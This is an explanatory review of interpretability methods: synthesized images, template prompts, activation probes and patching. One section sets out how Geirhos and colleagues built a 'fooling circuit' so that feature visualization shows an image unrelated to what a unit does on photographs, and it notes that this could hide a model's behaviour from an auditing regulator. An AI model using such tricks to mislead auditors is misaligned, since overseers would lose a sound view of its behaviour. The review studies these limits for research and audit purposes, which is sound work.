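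Without further constraints, the synthesized image is mostly noise and fine repetitive patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't resemble anything in a photograph. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give the wrong answer. Researchers don't fully understand why the patterns form, but part of the reason seems to be that some layers skip positions or pool neighbouring values, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

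The remedy is a penalty for implausible images. If *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation for the image *x*, the procedure looks for

*x*\* = argmax [*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)],

which is the image with the highest value of the expression in brackets. *R*(*x*) is large for images that are implausible by some measure, and λ sets how much this matters.

*R* determines how natural the result looks. A weak penalty might add up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses fine noise but also discourages edges. Many researchers also shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can grow. This acts like a penalty, although it isn't a term in the formula. A much stronger constraint allows only images that a second network, trained to imitate photographs, can generate. The results look the most realistic, but it may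 be unclear which details come from the unit and which from the image generator. The strongest constraint allows only the photographs in a dataset, so the procedure just picks the ones that activate the unit most.

The two-input network from the first section, with its output *y* = *x*₁ + 2*h*, shows how much a synthesized image can depend on the penalty. Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two pixels of an image, each between 0 and 1. The pixels are always equal in natural inputs, so a reasonable penalty is *R* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)², and the best image is the one that maximizes *y* − λ*R*. If λ is less than 1, the best image is (1, 0). Its output is 2, but half of that comes through *h*, which no natural input activates. If λ is greater than 1, the best image is (1, 1), with an output of 1.

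On natural inputs the output depends only on *x*₁, but the image (1, 0) suggests that *x*₂ suppresses the output, and (1, 1) suggests that *x*₂ contributes to it. With a weak penalty the procedure may find a hidden pathway, while with a strong one it may include things that only accompany the cause. *Feature Visualization* describes much the same trade-off for real networks.

The article's main argument for synthesizing images is that it separates what activates a unit from what merely tends to appear alongside it. Dogs' eyes usually appear in dogs' faces, so a unit that detects eyes and a unit that detects whole faces could respond most strongly to the same photographs. A synthesized image can contain eyes without a face. Rust and Movshon defended artificial stimuli on similar grounds. The photographs that activate a unit most also depend on which collection the researcher searches, and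 the same problem arises with text in language models.

A dataset of photographs shows what activates a unit weakly or moderately as well as strongly, while optimization usually gives one extreme example. In one case from the article, a unit's synthesized image contained two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The researchers then synthesized several images at once, optimizing them to differ from each other as well as to activate the unit. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit most strongly broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur.

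Here the hypothesis came from the synthesized images and was tested on photographs. But rewarding differences between the synthesized images can also introduce details unrelated to the unit, such as eyes. Some units respond to odd mixtures of things. One responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no single image could have described it.

### Predicting a unit's response from examples

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether synthesized images help people predict what a unit does. They used InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each unit was a channel, which applies the same weights at every position in the image, and they averaged its activation over all positions.

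In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it very little. These were either all synthetic or all photographs. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. When they chose correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

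In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was even larger. Participants scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. With only one strongly activating reference image, the scores were 64% and 73%. People familiar with this kind of network did no better than others. Scores were also higher with photographs for channels chosen because their synthetic images seemed easy to interpret, so an unlucky choice of channels does not explain the result.

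One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that the main purpose of explaining a network is to understand how it treats natural inputs. This is a good reply if the aim is to predict activations, but it does not address the argument about causes. Suppose a channel responds to dogs' eyes, and its top photographs and the correct test photograph all show dogs' faces. A participant who believed the channel detects faces, fur, or even lawns could still pick the right photograph.

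In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which knowing what activates a channel should help. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding part of the picture. They placed the patch where it made the activation as low as possible in one copy and as high as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who knew that the channel responds to eyes, for example, would choose the copy where the eyes were still visible.

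The team recruited participants online and analysed the answers of 50 people in each of five groups, all of whom had passed checks on the quality of their work. The groups differed only in the reference images they saw:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% in each group |
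| None | 60% |

Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others. Some simple rules that use no reference images, such as choosing the copy in which the patch hides less of the main object, reached 63% accuracy. Two researchers who had designed the task did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants.

Synthetic images had no clear advantage in this task, though they should have had one if they isolated causes in a way that people could use. But the photographs lost their lead of ten points or more from the earlier experiments, so some of that lead may have come from matching features that merely accompany the cause. The two tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

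Another possible explanation is that the task was too hard for any reference images to help much. The blurred photographs showed directly which part of each photograph mattered most, and they didn't help either. For most units, accuracy was close to chance or just above it, and people tended to do better when the two patches differed more in their effects on the activation.

The patches are also an imperfect test of causal understanding. A photograph with a flat square in it is not a natural input, and the edges of the square could affect a channel. A square of fixed size may also cover much of a dog's face when it covers the eyes. A participant who wrongly thought that the channel detects whole faces rather than eyes would then still give the right answer.

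### Networks altered to mislead the method

These experiments measured what people learn from the pictures and assumed that the pictures are accurate. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a "fooling circuit" to InceptionV1 and showed that a unit's synthesized image can be unrelated to its response to photographs.

Let *F* be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and *D* that of a unit that responds to donuts. The team trained a small classifier, *E*, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that appear during feature visualization. The rest of the circuit amounts to three more units:

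*B* = ReLU(*D* − *kE*)

*C* = ReLU(*F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

*A* = *B* + *C*

Here *k* is a large constant. When the network receives a photograph, *E* is 1, so *B* is zero and *A* equals *F*. During feature visualization, *E* is 0, so *C* is zero and *A* equals *D*. Unit *A* therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its synthesized image shows a donut. The researchers deliberately built the route through *B* as a hidden pathway.

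The classifier's task is easy because feature visualization starts from noise and never produces an image that could pass for a photograph. The classifier correctly labeled 99.49% of held-out test images. The team could swap the synthesized images of units in the last layer arbitrarily by repeating the circuit for each unit. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the procedure produce a chosen picture, such as the *Mona Lisa*, by replacing *D* with a new unit whose weights formed that picture.

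In a second method, which did not need a classifier, the team added the output of a new unit to that of each existing unit in one layer of another network, ResNet-50. Each new unit worked like *h* in the two-input network. The team set the new units' thresholds so high that photographs did not activate them. Synthesized images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so the new units became active during optimization and determined what the images looked like. All 512 units in the layer ended up with almost the same synthesized image, while the network's accuracy did not change.

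A company could in principle use such tricks to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator who audits it with feature visualization. It would need full control of the model, and the regulator would have to use a fixed procedure. Geirhos and colleagues do not know whether this could become realistic, and they intended the altered networks mainly as a proof of concept.

For ordinary networks, the silent units are the more worrying example, because training is unlikely to produce a detector for synthetic images by accident. Training mostly constrains how a network responds to images like those in its training set, so a unit could respond in almost any way to very different images. Feature visualization searches for the images that produce extreme responses.

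### The same-path check and its limits

Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, using an unaltered InceptionV1. They synthesized images for units in its last layer, where each unit corresponds to a known class such as cats. If the synthesized image of a cat explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate mostly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

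The team measured this at every layer by correlating the activations that pairs of images produced. They rescaled the average correlation between synthesized images and photographs of the same class as

score = (*S*ₛ − *S*₀)/(*S*₁ − *S*₀),

where *S*ₛ is that average, *S*₁ is the average for two photographs of the same class, and *S*₀ is the average for photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that a synthesized cat is as similar to photographs of cats as they are to each other, and a score of 0 means that it is no more similar to them than a photograph of a pizza is.

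The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The rise is not very reassuring, because the procedure had optimized the images to activate a unit in the last layer. The model metamers of Feather and colleagues, described in the first section, also matched natural activations at late stages but not at early ones. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the network processes synthesized images along different paths from photographs, and that these images therefore do not explain how it processes photographs.

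The benchmark is a little unfair to synthesized images, which are supposed to be useful because they isolate the cause of a network's response. Photographs of aeroplanes resemble each other partly because many of them contain sky. A synthesized image that isolated the cause would leave out the sky and so score less than 1, even if it showed exactly what the network uses to recognise aeroplanes. Low scores in the earliest layers may not matter much, since two images can show the same object with different colours and textures.

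But this does not easily explain scores near 0 in the middle layers, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. A synthesized cat with recognisable ears and paws should at least activate the same ear and paw units as photographs of cats. The evidence so far covers only one network, one method of synthesis, and images synthesized for units in the last layer. Researchers often want to interpret units in the middle of a network, and images synthesized for those units might score differently.

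Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the problem extends beyond particular procedures. Suppose a researcher knows exactly which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. To predict the unit's activation for another image, the researcher could guess the midpoint of the range, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The team proved that for neural networks in general, including those trained in the usual way to fit data, no method of using this information can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

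The reason is easy to see with two pixels, each between 0 and 1. Take the functions

*f*(*x*) = 0.9*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ and *g*(*x*) = 0.1*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂.

Both functions have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so feature visualization gives identical results for them. But at (1, 0), *f* is 0.9 and *g* is 0.1. Even for a weighted sum, the extremes reveal only the signs of the weights, not their sizes. Of the functions the team lists, the extremes fully determine only constants and straight lines in a single variable. A researcher who knows that the activation can change only slowly as the image changes can also predict it roughly.

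These results are about guarantees for every possible image, including noise. In practice, researchers care mostly about photographs, look at several synthesized images, and have some idea of what units tend to detect. The participants who scored 82% with synthetic references did much better than chance, so the images can be informative without a guarantee. The argument also applies to the photographs that activate a unit most, since these are extremes and don't determine how the unit responds to everything else. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network, not to confirm hypotheses about it, and always combining it with dataset examples. They add that a model's developer can manipulate those examples as well.

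### Driving neurons above their natural range

Nobody knows all the connections to a neuron in the brain, so researchers cannot calculate its gradient directly. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network Reveals Coding*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) searched for images by trial and error. They recorded neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques while the monkeys looked at images from a generator network trained on more than a million photographs. The generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image.

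Each experiment began with 40 images made from random grey textures. The team ranked them by how many spikes each evoked, kept the lists that produced the top ten, and created 30 new lists by combining and randomly altering earlier ones. They repeated this for up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours. The generator serves as *R* because the search can only reach images that the generator can make. Ponce and colleagues considered this restriction sensible because the brain, like the generator, learns from real-world images.

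In 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys, the neurons' responses to the evolved images changed significantly over the generations. Responses increased by an average of 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the animal. Responses to a fixed set of reference images stayed about the same or fell slightly. The strongest responses to evolved and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and in 24 of these the response to the evolved images was stronger.

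Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used an artificial network as a model of the brain. With images synthesized from this model, they predictably raised activity at chosen V4 sites above naturally occurring levels. They also controlled groups of V4 sites more independently than anyone had before, though not perfectly.

"Above natural levels" can only mean above the levels that the tested natural images produced. Ponce and colleagues tested one neuron with 2,550 natural images. If one photograph in 100,000 would drive a neuron very strongly, a random set of that size would have only about a 2.5% chance of including one. At another site, the best natural images were photographs of one of the monkeys' daily caretakers in a mask and gown, which evoked slightly stronger responses than the evolved images did. Without these photographs, the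 evolved images might well have seemed to exceed the site's natural range.

The evidence for artificial networks is better because researchers can test them on far more images. Ponce and colleagues also tried their method on CaffeNet, an image classifier, and most of the evolved images activated their target units more than any of over 1.4 million photographs did. For a unit that responds to honeycombs, the best evolved image produced about 1.4 times the activation of the best photograph.

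A synthesized image may evoke a stronger response than any photograph does, even if it acts only through pathways that photographs also use. Suppose a neuron adds 10 spikes per second for each of three features, and no photograph contains more than two of them. An image with all three evokes 30 spikes per second instead of 20, and it reveals the neuron's tuning more clearly than any photograph does. But if the extra 10 spikes came from a pathway that photographs never activate, like *h* in the two-input network, a researcher would attribute to the neuron a feature that plays no part in ordinary vision. Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases by the size of the response, because it is the same in both.

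A better test is whether the synthesized image helps predict responses within the natural range. Ponce and colleagues report that neurons tended to respond more strongly to new images that more closely resembled their evolved images. In some cases, the features also matched. For example, one neuron's evolved images repeatedly showed a brown shape topped by a smaller pinkish or brown region with dark spots, and five of the ten natural images that drove it most showed a monkey's head and torso. Separate experiments produced similar images at the same site and different images at different sites. Those differences must come from the neurons because the generator was the same throughout, but features that appear at many sites could still come from the generator.

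These findings make it likely that the evolved images contain features that matter in natural vision. They do not show that every detail matters, or that the extra response comes through the usual route. It could help to apply the check that Geirhos and colleagues used, by recording from an earlier visual area and comparing its activity for evolved and natural images that drive the same later neuron.

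Images synthesized from a model of the brain reflect the model's errors too. An undated conference abstract, *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compares two versions of ResNet-50, one trained to resist adversarial examples. Both predicted the responses of a monkey's inferior temporal neurons to natural images almost equally well. The researchers then used each version to make series of images intended to raise a neuron's activity in steps, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. The two versions differed dramatically in how well their images controlled the neurons, and responses to images from the resistant version reliably followed the intended steps.

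If tested only on natural images, these two models would have looked equally good, much as recordings of natural activity failed to determine the circuit in the previous section. The comparison also suggests that when an image synthesized from a model fails to drive the neuron, the image most likely activates the model through something the brain lacks. Victor considers such images especially incisive tests of V4 models because they show whether a model can predict activity outside the range that natural images evoke.

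Synthesis can also start from a photograph instead of noise. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) aim to control chosen neurons deep in the visual system by altering natural images. This allows a more direct comparison than an image built from scratch, because the same neurons' response to the original photograph serves as a baseline.

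Victor also speculates that the unusually strong responses to synthesized images may be a sign of activity patterns that lie off the natural manifold. Recording one neuron at a time cannot settle this, because a neuron could fire above its usual rate while the population's activity stays close to a natural pattern.

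## Template prompts and natural text in language models

Researchers studying language models usually build their inputs from a template, a fixed sentence with slots for names, places or objects. The resulting prompts are grammatical English, so they are much less artificial than a grating or an image synthesized from noise. But thousands of them may differ only in the words that fill the slots, while the text people give these models is far more varied.

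Templates are popular because they let researchers change one fact in a prompt and keep everything else the same. If the model then answers differently, the changed fact caused the difference. Such pairs are rare in ordinary text, where a change of subject usually also changes the grammar, length and style. Two prompts from the same template also line up word for word, so researchers can compare the activations at each position or patch them from one run into the other.

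### The indirect object task

The best-known template comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. The team wrote 15 templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and explains that it is appealing because the answer is a single word-piece, which makes scoring easy, and the prompts vary only in ways the researcher controls.

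The model gives a raw score, called a logit, to every word-piece that could come next. The difference between the two names' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities:

*P*(Mary)/*P*(John) = e^(logit of Mary − logit of John).

Over 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35 to 1. The model gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. But its average probability for that name was only 49%. Most of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names, which this measure does not include.

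Wang and colleagues used patching to find a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. At each word, an attention head gives weights to earlier words and copies information from those with the most weight. In the team's account, some heads detect that John has appeared twice, others use this to steer attention away from John, and a last group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

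To test the circuit, the team held every attention head outside it at its average activation over prompts that had the same grammar but used three different names, so that there was no single right answer. The circuit still produced 87% of the full model's logit difference.

In all 15 templates, one of two people gives something to the other, and the giver's name appears twice and the receiver's once. The model could therefore succeed by choosing the person who isn't the giver, the name that appears only once, or the name that appears least often. These rules give the same answer for every prompt in the set, but they often give different answers in ordinary prose.

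### Repeating the other name

Wang and colleagues separated the rules by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, so that both names appeared twice. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. Repetition affects the model's choice, as the circuit implies. But the model still preferred the right name in about three quarters of the prompts where both names were repeated, even though removing repeated names would have left it none to choose from.

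Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit itself on such prompts, using 200 of each kind. They measured the average logit difference for the full model, the original circuit, and a version of the circuit with added connections:

| Times the prompt names the receiver | Full model | Original circuit | Expanded circuit |
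|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain, on prompts that its three steps should not be able to solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers isolate a circuit. In the original prompts, only the second "John" repeats an earlier name, so the circuit includes the connections from that word to the heads that detect repetition. The test replaces the corresponding connections from all other words with averages. On the new prompts, the circuit therefore receives the information that John is repeated but not that Mary is, which in effect gives it the answer. The team calls this S2 hacking, after the label for the second mention of the subject. It could not have shown up on the original template, because Mary is never repeated there.

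To explain the full model's behavior, the team restored the connections from the repeated mentions of Mary, adding 10 for the second mention and another 10 for the third. These connections make the circuit worse at the task and more like the model. Both expanded circuits contain all the original heads, and the original circuit accounts for 92% of the connections in the first and 85% in the second.

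Those two percentages are weak evidence of reuse, because the team built the new circuits by adding to the old one. The same heads also mattered most when the team measured every head's effect on the new prompts, which is more convincing. But the expanded circuits reproduce only about 77% of the model's logit difference, compared with 90% for the original circuit, and the new prompts are still similar to the old template, with one or two sentences added.

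### Circuits for different wordings

Even if the same heads are involved, they may be doing something different. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt, including the signals that pass between heads. They varied the wording of the indirect object task in 15 ways and also reversed the order of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they fell into more groups, which followed the wording.

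One of GPT-2 small's name movers takes part in both groups, but its input signals differ greatly between them. When the receiver is the second of the two names, earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. This can't work when the receiver comes first, so the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues used another language model to describe the signals, so they consider the descriptions suggestive, not conclusive. But the finding explains why the mechanism may not always be the same, even though Nainani and colleagues found the same heads in every circuit.

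In other cases the connections differ too. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied how models choose between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The book on the table". In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections, though circuits for prompts within the same group overlapped substantially. Random variation between prompts would have reduced the overlap within groups as well. Wu and colleagues argue that because the possible templates are endless, researchers may never find a complete circuit for a task.

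Two circuits with different connections could still do the same job, so it is also useful to test whether one can replace the other. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran this test on 136 pairs of task variants in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. For the indirect object task, the corresponding numbers were 3, 14 and 4.

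Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred fully. The 86 pairs that transferred in only one direction are ambiguous, because a circuit for a complicated variant may contain everything needed for an easier one. Only the 7 pairs that failed in both directions are strong evidence of different mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues also found that using a wider range of prompts does not necessarily solve the problem. They mixed arithmetic problems with a task about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 means a circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than a model with the whole circuit disabled. The combined circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. But the circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit for the boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The search had put two mechanisms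 into one circuit, and researchers could not have told this from the combined circuit's scores. The same could happen when researchers average over several templates for what they believe is one task.

Other results are more favourable to templates. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits found with paraphrased prompts had an average overlap of about 0.80, where 1 means identical. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording an instruction changed a circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of data did. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared circuits of up to 500 connections for one indirect object prompt and found 66 connections that appeared in all of them. This suggests that the circuits share a common core but vary outside it.

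*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for subject-verb agreement that also works on other templates and on naturalistic sentences. The researchers made six changes to the main template, and for all but one of them the circuit accounted for 81% to 88% of the behaviour, compared with 83% for the original. The exception was adding an adverb before the verb, which is common in English.

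These studies used different models, methods and measures of similarity, so they don't support a single estimate of how often circuits survive rewording. Only some circuits do, and how natural a prompt sounds doesn't reliably predict which ones. The models were also small by the standards of 2026. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, and the largest model studied has about 12 billion.

### One attention head over web text

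Another approach is to choose one component and study what it does across all kinds of text. In the indirect object task, Wang and colleagues found two heads that lowered the score of the right name. They called these heads negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge its predictions. From the template prompts alone, it was hard to see why a model would have learned to lower the right answer's score.

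In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads on OpenWebText, a public recreation of the web pages used to train GPT-2. They found that it mainly prevents needless repetition. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that appearance and lowers the word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely.

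This also explains the head's puzzling behaviour in the template. The name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so the head suppresses it. Copying an earlier word is correct in every indirect object prompt, so the head always looked harmful. On web text, where copying is often a mistake, the head improves the model's predictions overall.

The team first sampled from the 5% of cases in which the head most helped the model's predictions, and classified 80% of the sample as copy suppression. Extreme cases may be unrepresentative, so they also examined the head's weights. About 85% of the word-pieces in the vocabulary are among the ten that the head suppresses most when it attends to them.

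They then measured how much of the head's effect this mechanism explains. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the result with removing its direct effect on the output altogether. Let *D* be the average change in the model's predictions, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The share explained is

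1 − *D*(only copy suppression kept)/*D*(whole direct effect removed).

This came to 76.9%, so if removing the whole effect changes the predictions by 100 units, keeping only copy suppression leaves a change of about 23.

The 76.9% figure is based on an average of the changes, so it gives most weight to the places where the head matters most. In the 1% of cases where removing the head had the largest effect, the share was 88.1%. The overall figure is therefore a good summary of the head's influence on the output, but it does not mean that the head suppresses copying at that share of words. McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when the head becomes active or how strongly.

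The head does lower the right name's score in the template, but the general description that this result suggested did not hold. The template was still useful for studying how later heads compensate for damage. When the team disabled the name movers, which copy names to the output, the head and its partner had less to suppress. This accounted for 39% of the later heads' compensation, which would have been difficult to measure in ordinary text because it has no fixed pair of answers to compare.

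### One unit and several collections of text

Natural text can also mislead researchers, especially if it all comes from one source. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the meaning of individual units in BERT, a language model Google introduced in 2018. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and listed the ten sentences from each collection that most activated a given unit.

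The Quora questions that activated unit 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list suggests a simple interpretation of the unit, but the three interpretations are unrelated.

Unit 221 was typical. Two people independently judged each list without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for 25 randomly chosen units, but in only 14% of the lists of random sentences. On average, a unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The team also tested random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all the units, and found patterns in 82% of their lists of top sentences. A clear pattern in a unit's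 top sentences is therefore no evidence that the unit has a special meaning.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a unit's activation is

*a* = 0.6*m* + 0.8*d*,

where *m* measures how much a sentence is about music and *d* how much it is about dates, both from 0 to 1. In a collection of questions where *d* is always 0, the top sentences are about music and have an activation of 0.6. In an encyclopedia where *m* is always 0, they are about dates and have an activation of 0.8. Each collection reaches only one corner of the space, so each reveals one part of the mixture. Almost any other pair of positive weights would give the same two lists, and so a random direction can look as meaningful as a unit.

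The four collections of sentences occupy largely separate regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could tell which collection most sentences came from. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours. They may share a topic even if the activation along that direction does not increase with that topic elsewhere. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one found patterns in 56% of the lists and another in 92%.

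Some directions do have a consistent meaning, but looking at the top sentences from one collection is a bad way to find them. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of combinations of unit and word in a single collection, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The pattern held in all four collections for only 1.9% of combinations, but chance alone would almost never produce that.

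The team recommends testing an interpretation on several collections. Looking at sentences with moderate activations would also help, as McDougall and colleagues did when they measured their attention head's effect across all their web text. Even in a large web collection, the most extreme examples may still come from one narrow kind of page.

### Training text for activation classifiers

The choice of text matters in a different way when researchers train an activation classifier. They collect examples with and without some property, such as honest and dishonest answers, run them through the language model, and record its activations at a chosen layer. They may use the activations at one word or average them over a whole answer. If **a** is the resulting list of activations, a typical linear classifier estimates the probability of the property as

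*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(**w**·**a** + *b*)).

Training adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b* until the estimates fit the labels as well as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged. If the classifier does well on new examples, the activations contain information that correlates with the property. As with recordings from a brain, this does not prove that the network uses the information.

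The examples can come from at least three sources. The model may have produced the behaviour without being asked, which is closest to what the researcher wants to measure but may be rare. The researcher may have instructed the model to produce it, for instance by telling it to lie. Or the text may come from elsewhere, such as a person or another model. AI researchers call text "on-policy" if the model generated it under the conditions being studied, and "off-policy" otherwise. When a model reads an off-policy answer, its activations may partly reflect that it would not have written those words itself.

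Suppose a model's activations have a value *q* along one direction, which is 1 when an answer is a lie and 0 when it is honest, and a value *c* along another, which is 2 when the prompt contains an instruction to lie and 0 otherwise. If every lie in the training set comes with the instruction and no honest answer does, the honest answers are at (*q*, *c*) = (0, 0) and the lies are at (1, 2). The linear classifier that separates them by the widest margin uses the score *q* + 2*c*, with a threshold of 2.5.

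| Example | (*q*, *c*) | Score | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer, no instruction | (0, 0) | 0 | honest |
| Lie, with instruction | (1, 2) | 5 | lie |
| Lie, no instruction | (1, 0) | 1 | honest |
| Honest answer despite the instruction | (0, 2) | 4 | lie |

This classifier is perfect on new examples from the same source and wrong on both of the other kinds. Adding honest answers given despite the instruction would fix it, because the widest margin would then depend on *q* alone. Templates offer the same remedy by providing pairs of examples that differ only in the property of interest. Such pairs are still necessary with on-policy examples. If a model mostly gives false answers to difficult questions, a classifier trained on its natural mistakes may learn to recognise difficulty rather than falsehood.

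*That's Not Natural* (2025) compared sources of training text for eight kinds of behaviour in language models. The way the responses were produced could substantially affect a classifier's performance, although the size of the effect varied by behaviour. A change in subject matter between training and testing lowered performance even more. A researcher who has no natural examples about the right subject may therefore do better with artificial examples about it than with natural ones about something else.

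Often only a few natural examples of a behaviour are available. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied how to train classifiers for spam and honesty in this situation. With only 1 to 10 examples of the behaviour, the classifiers did better on average when trained with many examples without it than with an equal number. Having a language model write more examples of the behaviour helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the classifier worse.

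Natural examples used for training can't also be used for testing, where they may be needed most. If a classifier detects 9 out of 10 natural examples, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Testing it on thousands of artificial examples would give a much more precise figure, but only for artificial text.

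## Choosing replacement values in ablation and activation patching

Researchers who patch a language model between matched prompts or ablate part of it must choose a value to replace the one the model computed. That choice can change which parts of the model seem to matter.

### Three runs of the model

A patching experiment uses two prompts with different answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" (Paris) and "The Colosseum is in" (Rome). The researcher runs the model on the first prompt (the clean one) and saves its activations, then runs it on the second (the corrupted one). The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, replacing one activation with its saved value from the clean run. If the model now favours Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark.

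The usual measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The effect of the patch is the share of the difference between the first two runs that it restores:

share restored = (patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted).

Suppose the measure is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The patch then restores (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 50%, of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs.

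A patch can also score well by damaging the model. If it disrupted the model so badly that neither city had an advantage, the logit difference would rise from −2 to 0, and the patch would seem to have restored 33%. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) therefore recommend checking the two answers separately. They still trust the logit difference more than other measures. Probability, for instance, can fail to reveal parts of the model that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments on the indirect object task, the right name had a probability of only 3% in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. They found both of the heads that suppress the right name when they used the logit difference, but only one when they used probability.

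The corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation locates where the model represents the language, while patching between prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre locates where it handles the landmark. Patching a part that does the same job in both runs has no effect, so patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel's country and one about Joe Biden's would not reveal a part that only makes the answer a country.

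### Restoring and corrupting

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by running the clean prompt and inserting an activation from the corrupted run. They call this "noising", even when it involves no random noise, and call the original direction "denoising". "Corrupting" and "restoring" are clearer names. Restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring back the clean answer, and corrupting it tests whether it is necessary for that answer.

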